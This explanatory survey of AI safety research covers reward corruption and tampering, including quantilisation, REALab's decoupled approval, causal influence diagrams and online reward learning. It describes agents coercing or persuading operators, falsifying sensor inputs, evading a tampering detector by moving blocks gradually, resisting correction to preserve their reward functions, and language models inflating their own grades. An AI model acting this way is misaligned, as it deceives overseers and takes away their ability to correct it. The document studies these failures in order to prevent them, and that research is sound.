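An agent that treats observed reward as evidence and maximises expected true reward can do as badly in the worst case as a reward maximiser. Both have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states not known to be safe, so with 100 such states the regret is 0.99. The first agent has no incentive to falsify anything, but it still has to decide which readings to believe. It settles on whichever observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, and that reward may come from a corrupt state.

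The agent gets evidence about a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot learns about the shower's reward only in the shower, where the sensor is broken, so more visits only repeat the same reading. Wei Dai's proposal to have the agent care about the world instead of its inputs removes the incentive to tamper, but it does not give the agent a way to tell which inputs are true.

### Asking about one state from another

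The first remedy is decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn the reward of one state while in another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot might ask someone whether it should stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with two states, at most one of which is corrupt.

| Feedback | Report from state 1 | Report from state 2 | Possible true rewards for states 1 and 2 |
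|---|---|---|---|
| Each state reports on itself | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Each state reports on both | The rewards are 0 and 1 | The rewards are 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. If the two reports disagreed, however, the agent could not tell which to believe. The theorem therefore requires that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. At most q of those reports can be false, so the majority is always right. If three states may be corrupt, the agent needs seven reports.

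Under this condition the agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time, and the average regret of the agent that maximises true reward falls to zero. The time bound is very loose because the proof relies on an agent that moves at random. The bound is about 330 billion steps for an environment with 25 states, four actions and an expected travel time of at most five steps between any two states.

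Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to three ways of learning what people want:

- **Careful human evaluations** can meet it if people give them while the agent is back in the laboratory, where it cannot corrupt them.
- **Stories** about good and bad behaviour can describe almost any state, and the agent can hear them in many places.
- **Watching a person act**, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, mostly reveals the value of nearby states. In one example, an agent misreads the person's action whenever it is in a certain state. It concludes that she wants it there and never leaves.

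The theorem was designed for faulty sensors, where corruption depends on the agent's location, but a human operator may be the source of every report. Once the robot has coerced her, she will praise it wherever it is, so several reports from her are no better than one. The majority vote works only if the reports come from people whom the robot cannot influence together. Otherwise the designer needs a safe state, where someone can judge the robot's conduct without fearing it and before it has changed her mind.

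The learning procedure is also unsuitable for this case. An agent that explores every state will eventually try coercing the operator. The theorem assumes the agent can always return to its earlier situation, which is false if the coercion is permanent.

### Choosing at random among good options

When the agent has no second source of information, Everitt and colleagues use quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. A maximiser goes to a corrupt state if that state has the highest observed reward, but a quantiliser probably avoids it if many of the states it picks from are uncorrupted.

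Let |S| be the number of states, and suppose that at least a fraction 1 − δ of them have an observed reward of δ or more. At most q of these are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q/((1 − δ)|S|). A higher δ improves the honest options but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt choice more likely. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the long-run regret per step is then at most

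$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

With one corrupt state in 1,000, δ is about 0.968. At least 32 states qualify, and the regret is at most about 0.06.

Other kinds of randomness do not give the same protection. Suppose one action leads to an honest state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that picks actions at random will usually end up in the corrupt state, but a quantiliser that picks at random between the two states has an even chance of avoiding it. Everitt and colleagues also define a version for environments where the agent must keep moving to collect reward. This version's guarantee is often weak because the agent spends much of its time travelling.

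They tested the simple version on a grid with 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. For comparison, they ran two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

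| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax (more random) choices | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed an average reward of about 0.92 because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser did much better on average, but its results varied widely from run to run because each run depended on one random choice. With one, two and four goal tiles, an agent that chooses evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile should earn 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 respectively. The results for two and four goals are close to these figures. With one goal they are lower, and at δ = 0.8 far lower, which the paper does not explain.

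The method depends on high-scoring honest plans being common. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantiliser could accept a score that much lower and choose among many winning strategies. In the operator example, however, honest work averages 0.7 a step over 1,000 steps and coercion averages 0.891, so only coercive plans would qualify at a threshold of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.7, the robot would coerce the operator 1% of the time if 99 honest plans qualified for every coercive one. The designer would have to be able to count the plans to know this probability.

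A similar problem arises when software generates N answers with a language model and selects the one a reward model scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this can lead to reward hacking if the scores are accurate only for typical answers. Its remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers instead of choosing at random.

### A reward made of movable blocks

Three years after the paper on corrupted rewards, a group at DeepMind took decoupled feedback from theory to trained neural networks. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated 3D world where the agent gets its feedback from physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents each feedback value. The agent can change the value it reads by pushing or carrying the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings.

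The blocks stand in for a person. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings and makes her dependent on addictive games, because this makes her preferences easier to satisfy. A designer can measure performance by the task she originally wanted done, but the assistant can learn only from her later ratings.

The companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), proposes an algorithm for this setting. The agent is approval-directed, meaning that it maximises only a supervisor's immediate rating of an action, and she considers the action's long-term consequences when she rates it. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from her answer.

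An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the supervisor rates working at 0.7 and pushing a block at 0, but pushing the block adds 5 to the next rating. An agent that asks about the action it takes sees 5 for pushing and 0.7 for working, so it learns to push. Now suppose the agent asks about an action drawn independently of the one it takes, and pushes the block 20% of the time. The average rating it sees is 1.7 for working and 1 for pushing. Tampering raises both averages by 1, so working keeps its lead of 0.7.

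Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action the agent might ask about. They prove that each learning step is then, on average, the same as it would be without corruption. For a version based on Q-learning, they also prove that the agent eventually learns the true differences between ratings.

### Results with trained agents

In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 each and could stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10. One of the two decoupled algorithms adjusts the policy directly (policy gradient), and the other estimates the value of each action (Q-learning).

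| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward maximiser with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent trained on rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

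Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval and looking only one step ahead. Such an agent tampers when its route to the apples takes it near the blocks, but it does not seek them out. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and in the policy-gradient version tampering fell to the level of an agent with no reason to tamper. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this comparison, because looking one step ahead is enough only when opportunities to tamper lie far from the agent's normal path.

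The detector was a neural network that ended the episode when it recognised tampering. It had caught all tampering by an earlier agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and escaped detection in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval does not require the supervisor to recognise tampering.

The experiments relied on other favorable conditions. Kumar and colleagues trained the supervisor, a neural network, with access to the true rewards, and they trained the agents for roughly 100 million steps. They had to place the blocks near the apples because the agents otherwise did not discover that they could tamper. They regard REALab as a test that a design can fail but not conclusively pass, because real agents would have many more ways to influence their feedback.

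### Judgements beyond the agent's hold

Moving a block shifts every rating equally, but persuading a person usually does not. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it specifically raises its own rating. Suppose the robot can talk the operator into rating persuasion at 1 instead of 0, while she still rates work at 0.7. If the effect lasts for one step and the robot uses persuasion 20% of the time, the average rating for persuasion is 0.2, and the robot learns to work. This fits their suggestion that the method may still succeed while such actions are rare. But if the operator stays persuaded, she rates persuasion at 1 no matter what the robot does next, and asking about a separate action no longer helps.

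A human reward-giver must therefore judge an action before it can affect her, or while unaffected by both that action and the agent's earlier ones. One impractical version of the algorithm has the agent describe each action and wait for a rating before carrying it out. This protects the rating from the proposed action but not from earlier ones. The reward-giver must also predict the results of actions that the agent may never take, and Uesato and colleagues assume she can do this accurately.

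*MONA* (2025) extends the use of approval with an agent that maximises the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the operator example, the robot would have no reason to start the 10 steps of coercion unless the overseer approved of the early ones. The method addresses reward hacking over many steps but still leaves the danger of hacking in a single step, such as a threat that works at once. *MONA* treats single-step hacking as the easier problem.

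When a language model grades its own work, there may be no person supplying the reward. Africa and Ting (2025) tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* When the models' own grades determined their reward, the grades rose substantially without a matching gain in accuracy, especially in summarisation. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, though some overconfidence remained. Africa and Ting caution that this separation may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it could still inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

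## Causal diagrams of reward tampering and input tampering

An experiment like REALab can show that an agent tampers with its feedback, but an agent that passes the test may still tamper elsewhere. In the 2021 paper that defined reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues seek stronger assurance by diagramming the causes and effects in an agent's situation. They use the diagrams to find designs under which tampering would not help the agent reach its objective. They prefer this to isolating or encrypting the reward process because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most defences.

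### Nodes, arrows and paths

The diagrams are causal influence diagrams, which consist of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares are decision nodes, which represent the agent's actions. Diamonds are utility nodes, which represent the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises (here, its rewards). Circles are chance nodes, which represent everything else. A solid arrow means that one variable can affect another. Dotted arrows into a decision node come from the variables the agent knows when it decides, and it can base the decision only on those.

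Influence diagrams come from decision analysis. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Koller and Milch first combined causal graphs with game theory by giving each agent its own decision and utility nodes. Researchers have since used such models to study recommendation systems that polarise their users, and to define deception and manipulation.

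Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with her fitness as its utility. Her fitness depends on the recommendation and on how active she is, so the diagram has an arrow from each to fitness. The system cannot observe her activity, but it knows her step count, which depends on her activity. An arrow therefore runs from activity to the step count, and a dotted arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation.

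Greater activity might improve her fitness, but no arrow leads from the recommendation to her activity, so the system cannot have an instrumental goal to change how active she is. If eating less made people less active, the diagram would need that arrow, and the system might then have a reason to influence her activity.

In general, influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, from a decision to a reward. Everitt and colleagues add that if X affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence X is to make it more informative about something else.

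A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow from X to Y means only that Y may depend on X. The actual probabilities could make Y the same whatever X is. Everitt and colleagues prove a precise version of this for diagrams with a single decision, after deleting the dotted arrows that carry no useful information. If a directed path still leads from X to a utility node, the agent gains from control over X under at least some probabilities, and if no such path remains, it gains nothing under any.

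### A grid with a changeable reward

Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to rewrite the score. To model this kind of tampering, Everitt and colleagues make the reward function a variable in the world. Let S<sub>t</sub> be the state of the world at step t, Θ<sub>t</sub> the reward function in use at that step, and Θ<sub>*</sub> the one the designer intended. The observed reward is R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>) and the intended reward is R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>*</sub>).

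The agent's first action A<sub>1</sub> can then affect the next reward along two paths:

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2.$$

The agent can earn reward along the first path by changing the world, as the designer wants, or along the second by changing the reward function. According to Claim 1 of the paper, a standard agent, which maximises observed reward, may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function unless that function already gives every state the maximal reward.

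Their running example is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. Two tiles hold the reward settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and each setting is either −1 or +1. The observed reward at each step is

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

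Whenever the agent stands on one of these tiles, that tile's setting switches to its other value. At the start, the settings wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's tile, she corrects the settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

The user assumes that the agent will neither walk around her nor step on the setting tiles, and Everitt and colleagues count either as tampering. An agent can therefore tamper with its reward function without changing it, by avoiding a correction.

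Three agents behave differently in this grid. The standard agent sets both tiles to +1 and collects everything. The other two score their plans with their current reward function. One takes into account that this function may change, so it avoids both the user and the tiles, keeps the faulty function and gathers rocks. The other ignores such changes when it plans. It neither avoids the user nor seeks out the tiles, so the user corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds.

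The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If each agent brings in everything it wants, the formula gives these rewards per step from then on:

| Agent | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Present function, foresees changes | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Present function, ignores changes | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

Only the agent with the lowest observed reward does what the user wants. The foreseeing agent does even worse by her standard than the one that rewrites its settings, because it prevents her from correcting an error that would have taken one step to fix.

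### Planning with the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues call the remedy behind the last two agents current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. At step k, the agent predicts which states each plan would lead to and scores all of them with Θ<sub>k</sub>, the function it has now. Its objective changes from

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{to}\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

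The agent cannot influence Θ<sub>k</sub>, because that function was in place before it acted. But at the next step it will score its plans with Θ<sub>k+1</sub>, which may be different. An agent might push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Behaviour that contradicts itself in this way is time-inconsistent, and the two versions of the remedy deal with it differently.

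The foreseeing agent (TI-considering, in the paper) predicts that its later actions will follow its later reward functions. Its diagram treats the agent at each step as a separate agent with its own rewards. For the agent at step 1, there is a path

$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3,$$

where R<sub>3</sub> is scored by the first reward function. The agent can thus affect what its successor does by choosing the successor's goal, and its own goal suits it best. Claim 2 is that, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it.

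The ignoring agent (TI-ignoring) plans as if it would choose all later actions itself using its present reward function. Changing later reward functions cannot affect such a plan's score, so the path disappears. Claim 3 is that this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, under only two of the three assumptions. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe the difference by which policy's results the agent predicts. One agent predicts the results of adopting a policy now that may be altered later, while the other predicts the results of that policy staying in force at every later step.

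The assumptions correspond to arrows missing from the diagrams.

1. The reward function is *private*. It affects the world only through the agent's actions.
2. It is *uninformative*, so it gives no clue to how the world will develop.
3. It is *state-based*. The score for a step depends on the state of the world at that step, and not on which reward function is in place by then.

The ignoring agent can do without the second assumption because it plans as if it would never see its later reward functions.

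This agent accepts correction but doesn't seek it. In the grid, the user stands on the direct route from the agent's starting point to the rocks and the diamond, so the agent, which has no reason to avoid her, meets her. If she stood in a far corner, it would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks. It also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidents, so it would walk across a setting tile on its way. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two versions depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

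The ignoring version can also be simpler to build, because it compares policies by their predicted states without forecasting its own future goals. The foreseeing version has to work backwards from the last step, finding the best action at each step for every possible reward function before it can evaluate the previous step. Some variants of the SARSA algorithm, which learns the value of an action from the action the agent actually takes next, may behave like the foreseeing agent, and Q-learning, which assumes the best next action, may behave like the ignoring one.

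In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment with an earlier grid, where the reward rule is made of words that the agent can push, as in the game *Baba Is You*. The rule initially rewards diamonds, as intended, but the grid has more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the word so that rocks were rewarded, and then collected rocks. A second agent learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it could collect, and used the one that matched the current rule. It did not tamper with the rule. The standard agent received more reward, but the second agent was much better at gathering diamonds.

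### Self-rewriting programs and the 2016 theorems

Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward function tampering. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. It makes a change only after proving that, under its current utility function, switching to the new code has higher expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search. It can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

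This protects whatever goal the utility function encodes. In Schmidhuber's typical example, the function adds up the rewards the machine receives as input. A Gödel machine of this kind has no reason to replace its goal of collecting reward, but it still has a strong incentive to influence whoever sends the reward. Schmidhuber notes that if the task is to repeat one action that activates a pleasure centre, the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

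Hibbard reached a similar result using expected utilities instead of proofs. His agent changes itself only if the change strictly increases expected utility, as measured by its present utility function, and he shows that such an agent will not change that function. Without the requirement of a strict increase, the agent might accept a change that leaves expected utility the same.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess program that receives reward for winning. A bug in its text interface lets it submit, instead of a move, a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. Whether it submits the command depends on how it evaluates the future, and three theorems in the paper cover the alternatives.

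A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, so issuing the command is optimal for it. With a discount factor of 0.99, it expects a value of 100, the highest possible, compared with 70 for an agent that earns 0.7 per step. In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its maximal utility, and people might find it hard to stop.

An *ignorant* agent evaluates the future with its current utility function but does not account for the effect of self-modification on its later actions. It is therefore indifferent to the self-modification command and may issue it by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts its later actions correctly. It predicts that a successor with a utility of 1 everywhere would stop trying to win, so it does not make that change. Everitt and colleagues prove that every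 policy a realistic agent switches to will still act optimally under the original utility function. The proof covers only situations the agent reaches, but it holds however ties are broken, so it does not need Hibbard's strict increase.

The realistic agent of 2016 plans like the foreseeing agent of 2021, and the ignorant agent plans like the ignoring one. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues treated ignorance as a fault that leads the agent to damage itself, and listed resistance to modification as the main risk of realism. If the designer specified the utility function wrongly, the realistic agent resists correction. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. By 2021, however, ignoring later changes was considered useful, because a user can correct an agent that doesn't care whether she does.

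The 2016 theorems also assume that the agent already knows which actions modify it, and do not cover false percepts. The chess program that leaves its utility function unchanged might still alter the chessboard program to report a win.

### When a person's judgement is the reward function

The diagram can represent an operator who sends reward by hand in two ways. If the robot's reward function adds up the rewards she sends, her judgement is part of the outside world, as it is for AIXI, and planning with the present function protects only the addition. To protect her judgement as well, the designer has to treat it as the reward function Θ and let the robot apply it to possible futures.

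Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this query access. It is easy to provide if the reward function is a program, since the agent can run it on any imagined state. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) likewise notes that the method is easiest to implement when the agent knows the reward function. A person cannot judge thousands of imagined kitchens, so the robot would need a model of her judgement, as in Hibbard's proposal.

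Even with a perfect model, a person is unlikely to satisfy the privacy assumption. A setting on a tile affects the reward and nothing else. An operator's opinion of the robot also affects whether she charges it, what she lets it do and whether she keeps it. This adds an arrow from the reward function to the state of the world, and with it a new path,

$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to S_3\to R_3,$$

which does not pass through any later action of the agent. A robot that judges everything by her present standard may then want to change that standard for the sake of what she will do afterwards. Everitt and colleagues mention a related failure, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

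For example, suppose the robot has 100 steps left, and the operator rates its work at 0.7 a step. She intends to scrap it after step 50, and no work will get done after that. The robot could spend its first 10 steps persuading her to accept sloppy work, earning nothing during those steps. She would then rate sloppy work at 1 a step, though by her present standard it is worth 0.2. The table gives the total each kind of robot expects.

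| What the robot maximises | Honest work | Persuasion, if she scraps it anyway | Persuasion, if she then keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 35 | 40 | 90 |
| Her present standard, ignoring later changes | 35 | 28 | 63 |
| Her present standard, foreseeing later changes | 35 | 8 | 18 |

In the middle column, her standard affects only the reward, so privacy holds. The standard robot persuades her, and the other two have no reason to. In the last column, her standard also decides whether the robot stays, and the ignoring robot now persuades her as well. It expects 63 because it assumes it will keep working as carefully as before, but it will adopt the lower standard and deliver 18.

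The foreseeing robot anticipates this and works honestly, but only because the sloppy work is worth so little by her present standard. If it were worth more than about 0.39 a step, 90 steps of it would be worth more than 35, and this robot would persuade her too.

A person can also violate the other two assumptions. Her judgement may be informative, and a foreseeing agent might then provoke her into changing her mind to learn something useful about the world from her reaction. If she objects to anyone altering her opinions, her judgement is no longer state-based, because it depends partly on her later judgement. Her objection could deter the agent from manipulating her, but it could also give the agent a reason to prevent her from changing her mind on her own.

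Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will often hold only in part, and recommend judging case by case how much the shortfall matters. They cite a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to obtain more "likes". If that is true, and the intended task is to show people useful content, these algorithms already tamper with their reward through the people who supply it.

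*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this case, in which an AI's actions can change the reward function of the person it serves. The same event can be good by her earlier function and bad by her later one, so someone has to decide which function counts. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each may either fail to avoid undesirable influence or be too cautious for practical use. Scoring the future with the present function settles part of this choice by definition, but it doesn't show that the present function is the right standard for judging how a person should change.

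### Falsified observations

In everything so far, the reward function sees the true state of the world. An operator sees only what her eyes or a camera show her, and the robot may be able to control that. To model input tampering, Everitt and colleagues give the reward function an observation

$$O_t=O(S_t;\Theta^O_t),$$

where the observation function Θ<sup>O</sup> describes how what it sees depends on the features of the world that matter for the task. The agent can change this function, which creates the path

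$$A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2.$$

Claim 6 is that a standard agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with the input to its reward function.

Some change in the observation function is normal, since a robot's view changes when it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues call it tampering when the agent pushes the relationship between its observations and the features that matter beyond the range the designer intended. They define the relationship by those features because a camera with a photograph in front of it still works perfectly, but its image no longer contains any information about the diamonds.

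In the second version of the grid, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The reward depends on the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to one of the four places in its view by visiting a special tile, or a fake rock by visiting another. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If it tries to add a fifth, all of them disappear. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area, without moving the real diamond.

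If an agent shares a camera with its reward function, tampering with the camera's input also impairs the agent's own view, which it needs to navigate. The incentive to tamper is stronger when the two use separate observations, because the agent can then corrupt the reward function's input and still see clearly. A human reward-giver normally watches the work with her own eyes, so a kitchen robot's need to see will not deter it from deceiving her.

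### Rewards for histories and for beliefs

Planning with the current reward function does not remove this path, since the agent can leave the function unchanged and feed it false images. Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies.

The simpler one is a history-based reward, which depends on all the actions and observations so far. This is Dewey's observation-utility maximiser under another name. It can reward the agent only for following one particular policy, like the utility function with which Dewey could reproduce any agent's behaviour. Claim 7 is that whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering. In the grid, one such function rewards the agent only for going one step up, then one step right, and staying there, so a detour to the tile with the fake diamonds gets no reward.

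A designer who knows the right sequence of moves could program them directly and would not need an agent that learns. In practice, the designer wants a reward function that recognises whether the task is complete and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to complete it. Such a function is hard to write if the agent can influence how the evidence looks. A history-based reward alone also does not prevent reward function tampering. The original function could include a penalty for replacing it, but the penalty no longer applies once the agent has replaced the function. The designer therefore has to combine a history-based reward with an agent that plans using its present reward function.

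The other remedy is a belief-based reward, which comes from Hibbard's model-based utility. An agent that plans needs a predictive model, which keeps a summary of what the agent has learned, called its belief state. The reward function takes this belief state as its input instead of the camera image. Fake diamonds on the lens earn no reward, for the same reason that Hibbard's cleaning robot gains nothing from a false picture of the floor. In the grid this works because the view is clear at the start and the agent can clear it again later, so a model trained to predict future observations does better if it keeps track of the real diamond.

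The reward function has to decode the agent's beliefs, and their format can change. Suppose a model encodes 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and the reward equals the first number. After further training, the model might encode the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 although neither the world nor the agent's belief had changed, and the agent would start doing the opposite of what it did before.

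Time-inconsistency therefore arises again, and an agent can respond in the same two ways. An agent that foresees the change may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8). It could then resist further training, even training that would make the model more accurate, unless it can ensure that the reward function changes to match. An agent that ignores the change has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

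Claim 9 solves input tampering only if the reward function reads the belief states correctly. If it misreads some of them, the agent may gain reward by entering those states, which is ordinary gaming of a bad reward function. The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. A belief state only summarises the agent's history, so it holds nothing about a task whose progress never shows in the observations. Everitt and colleagues note that this requirement can be eased by giving reward only when the history makes it clear that the task is complete, because the agent then has a reason to produce the evidence.

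With a belief-based reward, an operator would judge what the robot believes about the kitchen instead of what it shows her. This would stop the robot from gaining reward by staging a picture, but she would need a way to read its beliefs, and people generally do not have one for learned models.

A designer can combine the remedies. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that scores belief states with its current reward function and ignores later changes to that function and to its predictive model. They conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, neither reward tampering nor input tampering is an instrumental goal for this agent. However, it cannot prepare for corrections it expects. They also discuss agents that learn the intended reward function from data the agents have no reason to distort.

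### What the diagrams take for granted

Most of these remedies were already known. The paper contributes an account of which instrumental goal each one removes and under what assumptions. Some of the results also follow almost directly from the definitions. The 2016 paper that presents the theorems calls it nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well by its original utility function, since that is what the agent maximises.

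An analysis based on a causal diagram is only as reliable as the diagram's arrows. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, because it takes a causal graph as given and works out what the agent has an incentive to do. If a designer overlooks how an operator's opinion affects the operator's behaviour, she will leave out that arrow, and the analysis will wrongly show that the robot has no incentive to manipulate the operator. But the diagram makes the designer's assumption explicit, so someone else can object to it.

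To use the diagrams, someone must also label part of the world as the reward function. This is easy in the grid, where the tiles that change the reward are separate from everything else. It is harder in a real machine, where the actions that change the reward are mixed in with all the others. An agent that can query its current reward function can plan with it without these labels, but any claim that the agent does not tamper depends on them.

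Everitt and colleagues state that they also assume discrete time steps, well-defined channels for actions and observations, and a single fixed task. They consider agents that learn while acting in the same world where their reward is computed, and leave open how far the results apply to agents trained on data collected beforehand. They do not address side effects. An agent with no incentive to tamper will still pursue the wrong task if its reward function is badly chosen.

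The most serious restriction for present systems is that the agent must maximise the objective in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues say they deal only with outer alignment, which is whether the objective used in training is a good one. Inner alignment is whether the trained system pursues that objective. If training with diamonds produced a robot that pursued shiny objects, a diagram whose paths end in reward would no longer show what the robot maximises, so the absence of a path through the operator would not rule out a reason to manipulate her.

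## Learning a reward function that the agent cannot influence

An agent that plans with its present reward function and ignores later changes will accept a correction, but it cannot prepare for one. An agent that knows it is still learning its reward function can prepare by asking the operator what she wants, or by keeping two possible tasks open until she answers. But her answer also decides how much reward the agent can get, so it may try to influence her to choose a task that makes reward easy to get.

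In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when an agent has an incentive to manipulate the person whose feedback it learns from. "Online" means that the agent learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time. Designers keep a person involved so that she can correct the function when the agent finds an unintended way to score highly, but the agent can then raise its score by influencing her feedback. In one case the paper cites, an algorithm is supposed to ask a user for a secret password and gains reward when he enters it correctly, so it has a reason to tell him the password.

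### Riggable and influenceable learning

A learning process, in their definition, is any rule that takes a complete history h and gives a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R. The value of a policy π is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h).$$

The agent scores each history by the reward functions it will have learned by the end of that history. It can raise V by doing well under a given function, or by steering toward a history in which it learns a function that is easy to satisfy. Dewey's value learner has the same form. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include an agent that writes down its own goal and then reads it.

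Armstrong and colleagues propose two conditions for a good process. It is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. The agent may learn more or less, but it cannot push the result in a chosen direction. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment μ determine the probabilities of the reward functions, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in:

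$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. The properties of this process depend on what the child expects the parents to answer.

| What the child expects | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | No | No |
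| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | No | Yes |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the chance that the answer is "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot rig the result. But if the parents disagree, the child's career depends on which one it asks, so facts about the parents alone don't determine it. In the third row, the child picks its own reward function.

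Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in a weaker sense. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable replacement that leads to the same optimal behaviour. The replacement may use strange reward functions. For the process in the second row, if both parents answer "banker", the replacement gives the child a reward function of one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function.

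An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function rewards it for winning with that colour. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that it ends up being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

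### Worse by every candidate function

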